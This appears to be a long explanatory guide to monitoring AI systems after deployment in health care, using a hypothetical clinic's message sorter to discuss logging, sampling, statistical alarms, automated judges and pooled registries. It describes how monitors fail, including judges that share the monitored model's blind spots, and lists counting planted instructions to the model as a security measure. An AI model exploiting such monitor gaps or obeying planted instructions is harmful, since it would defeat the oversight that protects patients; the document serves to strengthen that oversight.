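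The harm may show up in a number that nobody connects with the system. In 2016, Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts officers. A 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann describes found that the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number, and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. Somebody had to look at the response times for emergency calls to discover this, because even a perfect record of detecting gunshots would not have revealed it.

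In the Lipps case, each organisation could see only part of what was happening. Clearview's terms allow it to collect data on when and how often customers search, but a search of a fake ID would have looked like any other. West Fargo knew which picture it had used, but another department sought the warrant. Fargo's detectives knew about the warrant but were mistaken about the picture. To spot the mistake, someone needed to compare the search with the warrant.

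An organisation has to monitor how a model is used as well as the model itself. That means finding out who now relies on the outputs, what they use them to decide, what other evidence they consider and whom the decisions affect. A log of inputs and outputs doesn't contain most of this information. Fargo's policy now rightly calls for a monthly review of each use of face recognition together with the outcome of the case.

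Even that review covers only the uses that officers report. It would have missed the match from West Fargo, because Fargo's leaders did not know that the system existed. Similarly, a clinic's audit of its sorter would miss the nurse with the personal chatbot account. The clinic has a better chance of finding such uses if it also works backwards from its decisions. It could pick 50 patients who asked for an appointment last month and did not get one, and ask the staff involved how they decided.

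## What does an institution do to monitor a system in use?

The clinic needs other checks besides auditing refused appointments. Most of them form a routine that starts before the sorter handles its first real message and continues as long as anyone uses it.

### Setting up

The clinic first lists every AI system it uses and names an owner for each. Purchasing records are a good place to start, but they don't show AI features that suppliers add to software the clinic already has. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have not agreed when such a feature is too small a change to need monitoring. Listing it takes almost no effort, and the clinic can decide later how closely to monitor it.

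The owner then writes down what staff may and may not do with the system. Nurses may use the sorter's labels to decide which adult patients' messages to read first. Nobody may use the scores to refuse appointments, and any other new use needs the owner's approval. If the clinic wrote down only the permitted use, the managers could argue that nobody had ruled out using the scores to refuse appointments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system.

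Next, the clinic measures a baseline. The 90% catch rate came from the integrator's test messages, so the clinic's nurses label a batch of their own patients' messages without seeing the system's labels. The clinic records how many urgent messages the system catches and how many false alarms it raises, overall and for groups such as Spanish speakers. The clinic should also record how long urgent messages waited before it began using the system, because it needs that figure to tell whether the system helped.

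An institution can't measure everything. To choose measures for its AI scribes, which draft notes from doctors' conversations with patients, the University of California, San Francisco, collected candidates from published studies and used a quick consensus process to pick a feasible first set, according to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*. That is a sensible way to begin, but participants in NIST's workshops warned of the "streetlight effect", looking only where data are easy to get. The clinic could measure the sorter's response time in an afternoon, but a nurse would have to spend time every week counting missed emergencies.

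### Collecting evidence

From the first day, the clinic keeps a log. Each entry holds the message, its language, its score and label, the cut-off, the versions of the model and prompt, and what the nurse did, including any override. In a real case, Duke University's health system uses a tool called Scout, which answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duke logs every use of a saved prompt with the response, its citations, its cost and any feedback. When a defect emerged, these records helped staff identify which users it might have affected.

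Every month, the clinic also runs a fixed set of old messages through the whole product, several times each. Developers build test sets like this from past faults. In May 2026, Duke's developers found that the part of Scout that retrieves evidence could occasionally fail midway, leaving Scout to answer without evidence. They moved the check for evidence to just before the final answer and added two tests that they now run before every release.

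A fixed set covers only the problems somebody has thought of, so each week a nurse also judges a random sample of new messages without seeing their labels. The sample has to include messages labeled routine, because any missed emergencies will be among them. The reviewer also needs the right expertise. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke who were evaluating a prompt for drafting discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and banned dose calculations, first in that prompt and later throughout Scout. The clinicians caught the error before the prompt went into clinical use, but the same kind of review would work afterwards.

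*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, found that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that reviewers may struggle to notice what a note leaves out. If the clinic's product summarises messages, the reviewer should therefore read the original message before the summary.

The clinic also collects complaints from patients and nurses and later checks what happened to the patients. Staff need an easy way to report errors. Duke built a structured form into Scout because informal reports had become too slow to sort through as more people used the tool.

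### Acting on it

This evidence helps only if somebody acts on it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's framework for this. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. Under the clinic's plan, the head nurse might review the catch rate for Spanish messages every Monday. If it fell below 75%, nurses would start reading every Spanish message on arrival, and the head nurse would call the integrator.

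This response suspends the system for one group only. If Spanish speakers send an eighth of all messages, the same as their share of urgent ones, nurses would have 125 extra messages a day to read promptly, or about an hour's work at 30 seconds each. If the clinic suspended the sorter altogether, nurses would have to read all 1,000 messages on arrival, which would take more than eight hours. The clinic should decide in advance where those hours would come from, because otherwise nobody will want to switch the system off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes both narrowing a system's scope and suspending it during an investigation.

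The clinic must also name the people who investigate and the person who may suspend the system. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, some organisations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinician who knows the setting, a data scientist who can interpret the results, and an IT specialist who runs the infrastructure. That arrangement suits malfunctions but is weaker against misapplication if all three answer to the managers whose policy is the problem. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviewing AI failures much as hospitals already review deaths and complications, under an authority that is independent of the system's developers and of dealings with the vendor. The clinic's reviewers should also be independent of the managers whose policy is in question.

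The head nurse reports the fault to the integrator, which can pass it on to the model's developer. A useful report includes the versions, the dates and a few examples without patients' names. These reports have no settled format. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a template as a starting point, because existing frameworks differ on how to define, monitor and report incidents.

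After the integrator repairs the system, or after any other change, the clinic repeats the fixed set of tests and compares the next samples with the baseline. It also adds the Spanish messages that the system missed to that set, so that the same fault can't return unnoticed.

### NIST's six categories

The six categories that Rao and colleagues use can help an institution check its plan for gaps. The clinic could begin with one measure in each category.

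| Category | What it covers | A measure for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of urgent messages caught in the weekly sample, by language |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Number of messages with no label after five minutes |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Share of wrong labels in the sample that the nurse on duty had corrected |
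| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Number of messages containing planted instructions to the model |
| Compliance | Whether its use follows laws, standards and internal rules | Number of times staff or software retrieved scores for an unapproved purpose |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Difference in waiting times for appointments between Spanish and English speakers |

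The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. The functionality measure would reveal the malfunction with Spanish messages, and the compliance measure could reveal the managers' appointment policy. Compliance received less attention than some other categories in both the workshops and the literature NIST reviewed. An institution that also gave it less attention would be better prepared for malfunction than for misapplication.

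### Where programmes break down

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, including research papers, practitioner surveys and the websites of monitoring tools. It divides monitoring into six stages. People define what to monitor, software observes the system and detects deviations, someone receives an alert, and people analyse the cause and respond.

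Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do most of the work of choosing measures and finding causes, and programmes tend to have trouble with these tasks. The most common complaint, made in 31 sources, was that it is hard to trace a fault to the part of the system that caused it. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, in 30 sources. Fifteen sources reported problems with badly chosen thresholds, which often produced so many false alarms that engineers stopped paying attention.

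Tracing a fault is hard partly because most tools cover only part of a system. Naveed and colleagues distinguish five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an AI agent takes, the servers, and the application where people use the outputs. None of the sources covered all five, and only eight covered four. A clinic whose tool covers only the model and the servers would not notice that its scheduling software had begun to use the scores.

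Another gap is that only two of the 94 sources monitored changes in the correct answers, though many tracked changes in inputs. Most of the methods in the review would have missed the inhaler recall, which made a routine request urgent without changing its wording.

There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled conditions, and nine reported tests on a live system. Most of the 45 were vendors' websites, where one would not expect to find careful trials, so the tools may be better than these numbers suggest. A clinic should still ask a vendor which real failures its product has caught.

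### What each signal can reveal

Good monitoring would compare every label with the correct one. Since correct labels are expensive and often late, institutions rely on indirect signals.

**Input statistics** are quick and easy to collect. The clinic can track the length of messages, their language or the share that patients dictate without anyone checking the system's labels. But a change in the inputs does not establish that accuracy has fallen, which is why *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate statistical tests. Tracking how often the system assigns each label can help a little more. Suppose the system receives 125 Spanish messages a day and used to mark 18% of them urgent. If it now misses five more emergencies a day, that share falls to about 14%. Somebody should then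 find out whether the patients are healthier or the system is worse.

**Override rates** measure how often people reject an output. A low rate may mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to real tools. Suppose the clinic's sorter misses eight urgent messages a day. Nurses who spot 80% of the misses will make about six corrections, but nurses who spot only 20% will make fewer than two, which will make the sorter look more accurate.

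Changes in the override rate are more useful, especially when tracked by group. If nurses spot half of all misses, the Spanish failure raises their corrections from four a day to between six and seven. Corrections to Spanish messages alone rise from one every two days to three a day, which is much easier to notice.

The clinic should look at how much clinicians change AI-drafted text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them, so the clinic learns almost nothing from whether a draft was edited.

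**Complaints** can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. However, participants in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and people won't report a problem if they don't know they can. A patient whose message waited until the next day probably doesn't know that software sorted it. Patients who can't get an appointment are more likely to complain, but they will complain about the appointment, so the clinic would have to connect those complaints with the scores.

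**Automated judges** are models that grade another model's outputs. A judge could recheck all 1,000 messages a day, which no human reviewer has time to do, and send disagreements to a nurse. But a judge that handles Spanish as badly as the sorter does will miss the sorter's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge that works in one hospital system may work less well in another, and recommends tracking its versions, checking it for drift and revalidating it periodically. The clinic would then have a second AI system to monitor. A narrower approach is to estimate uncertainty. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes an ensemble, or group of models, that estimates how uncertain a tool for detecting brain bleeds is about each scan, so that clinicians know when to look more carefully.

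**Delayed outcomes**, such as emergency visits, are the closest measure of the harm that the clinic wants to prevent. But they come after the harm has happened, and the clinic may never hear about a patient who went to a hospital elsewhere. The nurses' replies also change the outcomes, which can make a good system look bad.

The two failures at the clinic call for different signals.

| Signal | Would it catch the missed Spanish messages? | Would it catch the refused appointments? |
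|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Only if the messages have changed | No |
| Fixed test cases | Only if the system has changed and the set includes Spanish | No |
| Override rates | Yes, if nurses check carefully and the clinic counts by language | No, because the labels may be right |
| Weekly sample | Yes, but slowly, because it contains few urgent Spanish messages | Only if the reviewer also looks up what happened to the patient |
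| Complaints | Possibly | Probably, if somebody links them to the scores |
| Automated judge | Yes, if it reads Spanish better than the sorter does | No |
| Delayed outcomes | Yes, but late | Yes, but late, and only if somebody compares them with the refusals |
| Audit of decisions | Probably not | Yes |

Comparing signals also helps find the cause. If the catch rate for Spanish messages falls in both the fixed tests and the weekly sample, the system has probably changed, and the integrator should look at the prompt. If it falls only in the weekly sample, the messages or the correct answers have probably changed, and restoring last month's prompt won't help.

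### Logging and privacy

A complete log of patients' messages is a second copy of some of the most private things people write, and more people may see it than see the medical record. Monitoring by group adds to the privacy risk, because the clinic can't notice a failure in Spanish messages without recording each patient's language. Even with names removed, times and details of activity can still identify a person, as Rao and colleagues note. Nurses may object too. If managers use the override log to rate them, some will stop overriding the system, which would make the log unreliable.

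Each of the usual remedies gives up some ability to find failures.

- **Sampling.** The clinic could keep the full text of a random 5% of messages and only the scores, labels and versions of the rest. With six missed Spanish emergencies a day, it would then keep the text of about one every three days. It would do better to keep every message that a nurse corrects or a patient complains about as well.
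- **Retention limits.** The clinic could delete the text after 90 days, unless the law requires it to keep the log for longer. If a complaint arrived in the fifth month, an investigator would find a score but no message to compare it with.
- **Aggregated analysis.** Staff could see weekly totals instead of individual messages. Totals can reveal that something is wrong with Spanish messages but not what those messages have in common. They can also identify people in small groups, such as the only patient who writes in Icelandic.

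Yeh and colleagues had a language model classify the purpose of 80,465 Scout tasks from the wording of the prompts. They found that 92.5% were for direct clinical care and 1.1% were administrative, while the model could not infer a purpose for 3.1%. An institution could use similar aggregated analysis to spot new uses without anyone reading every prompt. This method would not work for the clinic's sorter, because managers who retrieve a score don't type in their reasons.

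The institution can also control where the log goes. Duke sends Scout's prompts and responses to an index for protected health information, and users accept an agreement explaining that their use is logged. If the clinic sends its log to an outside monitoring service, it shares patients' messages with another company. It may be able to avoid this by running the checks on its own computers and sending out only the totals.

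### How much monitoring is enough?

Few institutions could run this whole programme for every system, and they don't need to. Suppose the clinic also uses AI to suggest headlines for its newsletter. An employee reads every suggestion, and a bad one does little harm. That tool needs an owner, a short note on permitted uses and perhaps a yearly review. The sorter needs much more because it handles 1,000 messages a day, its mistakes are hard to see, and a delay can be fatal.

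Duke bases its checks on how many people use a saved prompt. A clinician may use a personal prompt without further evidence but must check every output. To share it with up to about five people, a team must test it on at least five patients and find it accurate, complete and relevant more than 85% of the time. Sharing it with up to about 20 people requires at least 30 test runs and a central review. A prompt for everyone needs formal approval and continuing automated checks. By the end of the study, staff had used 752 saved prompts, and only two had reached the stage of being available to everyone.

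Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds, and the lower ones look weak. To exceed 85% on five patients, a prompt must succeed on all five, but a prompt that fails for one patient in five would still pass about a third of the time. The number of users is also a poor measure of danger. A prompt that one doctor uses to add up opioid doses could do more harm than one that 500 people use to find a phone number. An institution should therefore consider the worst plausible result of an error and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it, as well as the number of users.

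An institution should monitor a system more closely when its use changes. At the clinic, such changes would include connecting the children's practice, removing the nurse who reads the routine pile, or using the scores for a new decision. A new model version, a sudden rise in overrides, or news of a failure at another clinic with the same product should also trigger closer monitoring. The managers' appointment policy would move the sorter into a stricter class even if its catch rate had not changed.

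An institution can also reduce its monitoring. If the catch rate stays steady for a year, the clinic might review its sample every month instead of every week. It should still ask the managers regularly what they use the scores for.

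## How many cases must be checked to detect a failure?

If the weekly sample contains too few messages, the clinic will miss real failures or mistake chance variation for a failure. Suppose the clinic counts a sorting error as serious if an urgent message lands in the routine pile, or a plainly trivial one, such as a thank-you note, lands in the urgent pile. On an ordinary day, there are eight errors of the first kind and twelve of the second in 1,000 messages, a rate of 2%.

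### When the nurse finds no errors

After an update, a nurse checks 300 randomly chosen messages and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate much above 1% would make this result very unlikely, but a rate just below 1% is still plausible.

If *n* checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence, according to a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If the clinic finds no serious errors in 300 checks, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten serious errors a day.

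The rule assumes that the nurse would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who study treatment harms, advises readers who see a result of "no adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the nurse spots only half of the errors, 300 clean checks are compatible with an error rate of 2%, which is no better than before the update.

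### Noticing that errors have doubled

Now suppose the clinic wants to know whether serious errors have risen from 2% to 4%. It has to accept some risk of being wrong in each direction. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has doubled (80% "power"). The number of messages to check is then approximately

*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

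Here *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance, and the numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the chosen 5% and 80%. The denominator is the square of the change in the rate. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives about 391 messages, which would take a nurse a little over three hours to check at 30 seconds each. The clinic would expect about eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13.

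Smaller changes take many more messages to detect. A rise from 2% to 3% takes about 1,400. The formula also applies only when the old rate is known. If the clinic never measured a baseline and has to compare two equal batches, it needs about 900 messages in each to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

### Small groups

To check how the system performs for a particular group of patients, the clinic needs 391 messages from that group. If the group sends 5% of all messages, a random sample must contain about 7,800 messages to include 391 of theirs, and reading them would take 65 hours. The clinic can avoid most of this work by sampling directly from the group's messages.

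| Who might be affected | Random messages to check | Days to collect 391 messages from that group alone |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 391 | Less than half a day |
| Spanish speakers (12.5% of messages) | About 3,100 | 3 |
| A group sending 5% | About 7,800 | 8 |
| A group sending 0.5% | About 78,000 | 78 |

For the last group, deliberate sampling saves reading time but doesn't help the clinic detect a doubling any sooner. These patients send five messages a day, so the clinic needs eleven weeks even if a nurse reads every one.

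Detecting a severe failure takes far fewer cases. When the sorter's catch rate for urgent Spanish messages fell from 90% to 40%, six such messages would have been enough to detect the drop. The chance of three or more misses in six is under 2% at the old rate and 82% at the new one. But only one message in 100 is both urgent and Spanish, so a random sample would need about 600 messages to include six, while a sample of only Spanish messages would need 75.

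In *KAISEN*, a study of audits on synthetic patient data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out that for measures such as the catch rate, the sample size that matters is the number of true cases in the smaller group, which can be a small fraction of that group. They also warn that when an audit finds no disparity, there may be none, the audit may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small, and the printed result looks the same in all three cases.

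*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same disparity in groups of different sizes. Its test confirmed the disparity in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an unconfirmed disparity in a small group as unresolved. An institution can then collect more data, combine similar groups or look for other evidence, such as how the system uses a feature that stands in for ethnicity. This is better than reporting "no significant difference", which most readers will take to mean that the system is fair.

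### Looking every week

A 5% chance of a false alarm applies to each test, so the overall chance grows with the number of tests. If nothing changes all year and the clinic runs an independent test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If it also tests ten groups separately each week, it should expect about another 26 false alarms a year, and the head nurse would soon stop calling the integrator when an alarm goes off.

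The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. But then the clinic needs about 900 messages a week, instead of 391, to keep the same chance of noticing a doubling. Each test also uses only that week's messages, so three slightly bad weeks in a row might not trigger an alarm.

Adding each week's results to a running total and testing the total doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this using an ordinary statistical bound with an intended error rate of 10%. The actual error rate stayed within 10% when they checked once, but quickly exceeded it when they checked again after each new observation.

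#### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score that rises with errors and falls with correct results. Hospitals often use these charts to monitor surgeons. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes, which works as follows for a rise from 2% to 4%:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each serious error adds ln(0.04 / 0.02), or about 0.69.
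3. Each correctly sorted message subtracts ln(0.98 / 0.96), or about 0.02, but the score never goes below zero.
4. The clinic investigates when the score reaches a chosen limit.

About 34 correct messages cancel one error's effect on the score. The score therefore keeps falling back to zero at the old rate of one error in 50 messages, but climbs at the new rate of one in 25.

With a limit of 3.5, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 5,500 messages and would take about 350 messages, on average, to detect a doubling. If a nurse checks 100 messages a week, that means roughly one false alarm a year and a delay of three to four weeks. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

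In a simulation with 100 X-rays a day, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* raised the share of unusual images from at most 1% to between 2% and 4%. A CUSUM chart detected the change on the first day, while a conventional chart of daily averages did poorly. However, the simulation only tested changes in inputs. The right alarm limit may also differ between sites. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, a limit tuned on one set of patients did not work reliably on another.

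#### Tests that allow constant looking

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes. Some newer tests limit the chance of ever giving one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains this kind of test as a bet.

The clinic can track an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets, message after message, that the clinic's error rate is above 2%. Each error doubles the gambler's money, and each correct message costs about 2% of it. If the rate is exactly 2%, the game is fair, meaning that the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair game is at most one in 20. If the clinic raises an alarm when the gambler reaches $20, its chance of ever having a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if it checks after every message for ten years. If the rate is 4% from the start, the alarm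 takes roughly 400 messages on average.

The CUSUM score is the logarithm of this gambler's money, except that the score cannot fall below zero. This matters when a failure begins late. After a year at 2% with 100 checks a week, the gambler would typically have almost no money left and would need more than 4,000 messages at the higher rate to reach $20, whereas the chart would need only about 350. The clinic must therefore choose between a strict lifetime limit on false alarms and quick detection of a late change.

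Podkopaev and Ramdas were the first to use such tests to monitor a deployed model for harmful changes. Their method calculates an upper limit for the error rate before launch and a lower limit for the average error rate since launch, which it updates as correct answers arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a margin the user has chosen. Harmless changes in the inputs should not trigger it. In one experiment with handwritten digits, most distortions did little damage, but shifting the image consistently triggered the alarm, even though it hardly affects a person's ability to read the digit.

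Because that method averages over the whole period since launch, it is also slow to detect a late change. To fix this, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and stopping when any test raises an alarm. Like CUSUM, this approach limits how often false alarms occur but no longer guarantees a low probability of ever raising one.

Prinster and colleagues detect changes faster by measuring how unusual each case and its correct answer are compared with earlier ones. On medical spending data, their test needed an average of 116 cases to detect a change, compared with 537 for the 2021 method. Both tests limited the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 1%. The new test also adapts to mild changes in the inputs to avoid needless alarms. The researchers later corrected their theory, which was missing an assumption, and they say the correction does not affect the experiments.

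Updates are another difficulty because earlier monitors of this kind give a valid guarantee only for one fixed model, according to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026). The paper offers a test for language models that answer from retrieved documents, and the test continues through changes to the system. The clinic's integrator may edit the prompt several times a year, so continuing the test through those edits matters more than a slightly faster alarm.

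### Correcting an automated judge

All of these tests need correct answers, and a nurse can supply only a limited number. Suppose the clinic has another language model grade every message. This judge flags 80% of serious sorting errors (its sensitivity) and leaves 97% of correctly sorted messages unflagged (its specificity). One day it flags 45 of the 1,000 messages, or 4.5%.

The error rate has not doubled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such figures with a formula that dates from 1978:

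true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the 3% that the judge would flag even if there were no errors. The denominator corrects for the errors the judge misses and for subtracting slightly too much in the numerator. For the clinic, the estimated error rate is (0.045 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.77, or about 1.9%. Of the 45 flagged messages, about 16 are real errors and 29 are false flags, so only about a third of the flags are right. The judge also misses about four errors.

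When errors are this rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. With a specificity of 96%, the same 45 flags would imply a true rate of 0.7%, and with 98% they would imply 3.2%. The clinic has to estimate specificity from messages that a nurse has also checked. If it draws those messages at random, then by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, correcting for the judge's errors takes about 2.7 times as many hand-checked messages as simply counting the errors in them to reach the same precision. In their tests, none of seven judges could beat direct human checking on one benchmark, although one judge did on an easier benchmark.

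The correction can still save work if the clinic measures the judge once and uses the result for months. But the judge's accuracy may change when the system it grades changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions and found that both judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. When the same correction was applied to both models, the worse one came out ahead in one comparison, with high confidence. If the clinic used the same correction before and after an update, it could conclude that the update had reduced errors when it had increased them.

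The clinic would also need to measure the judge again whenever the judge changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that replacing the judge can change the score even when the answers stay the same.

#### Combining a small sample with a large one

A better use of the judge is to refine a nurse's estimate instead of replacing it. Suppose the nurse checks 400 random messages this week and finds nine serious errors, or 2.25%. The judge flags 5% of those 400, but only 4.5% of all the week's messages. The nurse's sample was therefore slightly unlucky, because it contained more suspicious messages than usual. The clinic can lower its estimate a little:

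2.25% + 0.35 × (4.5% − 5%) = about 2.1%

The weight of 0.35 is about right for this judge. A useless judge should get a weight of zero, which would leave the nurse's figure unchanged. With this method, called prediction-powered inference, about 290 hand-checked messages give the clinic roughly the precision that 391 would give without the judge. This is a useful reduction in hand-checking, though perhaps smaller than one might expect given that the judge reads every message.

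Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build this method into a test whose results can be checked continuously. The test sets each weight using earlier data. Its limit on false alarms holds however poor the judge is, though a poor judge reduces the benefit. The method still needs some new hand-checked cases in every round, so the nurse has to keep reading cases.

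#### When the judge has the same blind spot

Suppose serious errors double to 4%, and the judge misses all the new ones because it misinterprets the same Spanish phrases as the sorter. In 1,000 messages, it still catches 16 of the original 20 errors and raises about 29 false flags. The total therefore stays at 45 flags and the corrected rate at 1.9%, about half the true figure. The nurse's random sample would include the new errors, but only if it also covers messages the judge did not flag.

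Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which the models accept false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, and their mistakes are independent, the share of false claims that both models accept is 0.5%. If the other model also makes every mistake the better one makes, that share is 5%, ten times as high, although each model's individual accuracy is the same.

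Choosing a judge from a different developer may not reduce the mistakes it shares with the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models from the same developer share more mistakes. But when Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models, pairing across families reduced the correlation without reliably reducing shared errors. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% or rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, depending on how the researchers read the models' internal activity. A more accurate judge may be a better choice than one from a different family. The models in this study judged fixed claims rather than each other's answers, where mistakes might overlap even more.

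Better models may not remove the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that can reveal some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The clinic could ask both models whether a message needs a reply today, and separately whether it can wait until tomorrow. If both models answer yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. But if a message describes a heart attack and both models answer no to the first question and yes to the second, the check won't detect the error.

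### Why small deployers need each other's data

For the group that sends five messages a day, the clinic would need at least eleven weeks to detect a doubling of errors, even if a nurse read every message and made no mistakes. Many clinics are smaller than this one. If a clinic has seen only 30 messages from a group and found no errors, the true rate could still be about 10%. Better software would not help much, because the clinic has too few cases.

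Suppose 20 similar clinics use the same version of the sorter and combine their results. Together they receive 100 messages a day from the group, so they can collect 391 in four days, with each clinic checking about 20. They can detect a shared failure within a week, whereas one clinic alone would need most of a season.

Radiologists have begun to pool data in this way. The American College of Radiology (2024) launched a registry called Assess-AI, which collects AI results from imaging centres along with details of the patients and scans. Four health systems were participating fully and dozens more were joining, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies argue that continuous monitoring through registries has significant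 advantages over periodic checks, partly because it gives developers combined data to improve their models.

Institutions can pool results without sharing patient records. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system that processed chest X-rays locally at two British NHS trusts and shared only aggregated results. The study tested whether the arrangement was feasible, not whether it found failures sooner. Several of the researchers work for the platform's maker.

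Pooling works best for detecting failures that the institutions share. If serious errors rise from 2% to 12% at one of 20 equal clinics, the combined rate rises only to 2.5%, so each clinic still needs its own chart to detect large local failures. The clinics must also record the same things in the same way, including the system's version and cut-off, and use the same definition of a serious error. Hospitals using Epic's second sepsis model needed very different cut-offs, so their combined raw alert counts would have been of little use.

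## How often do institutions find failures themselves?

Nobody knows what share of AI failures the institutions using the systems discover themselves. Public incident records suggest that they discover few of them, yet most US hospitals that use predictive models say they monitor those models. Both could be true, because the failures that newspapers report are usually ones that nobody caught and fixed in time.

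### Failures that became public

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They selected these from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, excluding scams, malicious misuse, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases with little bearing on monitoring. The organisations' own monitoring had detected 24 of the 480 incidents (5.0%). The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings.

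The researchers also looked for signs of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They found at least partial evidence of it in 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%), but in only 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

This comparison is partly circular. The researchers' software looked for evidence of monitoring by searching the incident reports for words about monitoring and checking how each failure was discovered. An incident that the organisation's own monitoring had detected therefore automatically met part of the criteria. A statistical test showed that the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, but a circular coding rule would produce such a gap too.

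A second comparison, with NIST's voluntary risk management framework, is less affected by this problem because the framework also covers how organisations respond to a failure, communicate about it and withdraw a system. Of the internally detected incidents, 95.8% showed high or moderate alignment with the framework, compared with 58.1% of the rest. This gap is much smaller than the first, and Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that it may also arise because organisations with internal monitoring tend to be better run in other ways.

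The 5% figure has a different weakness, which is that the database tends to miss failures that are caught early. Suppose the clinic's head nurse notices that the sorter is missing urgent Spanish messages, and the integrator repairs the prompt two days later. Journalists probably won't hear about it. If nobody notices until a patient dies, the story may well reach a newspaper and then the database.

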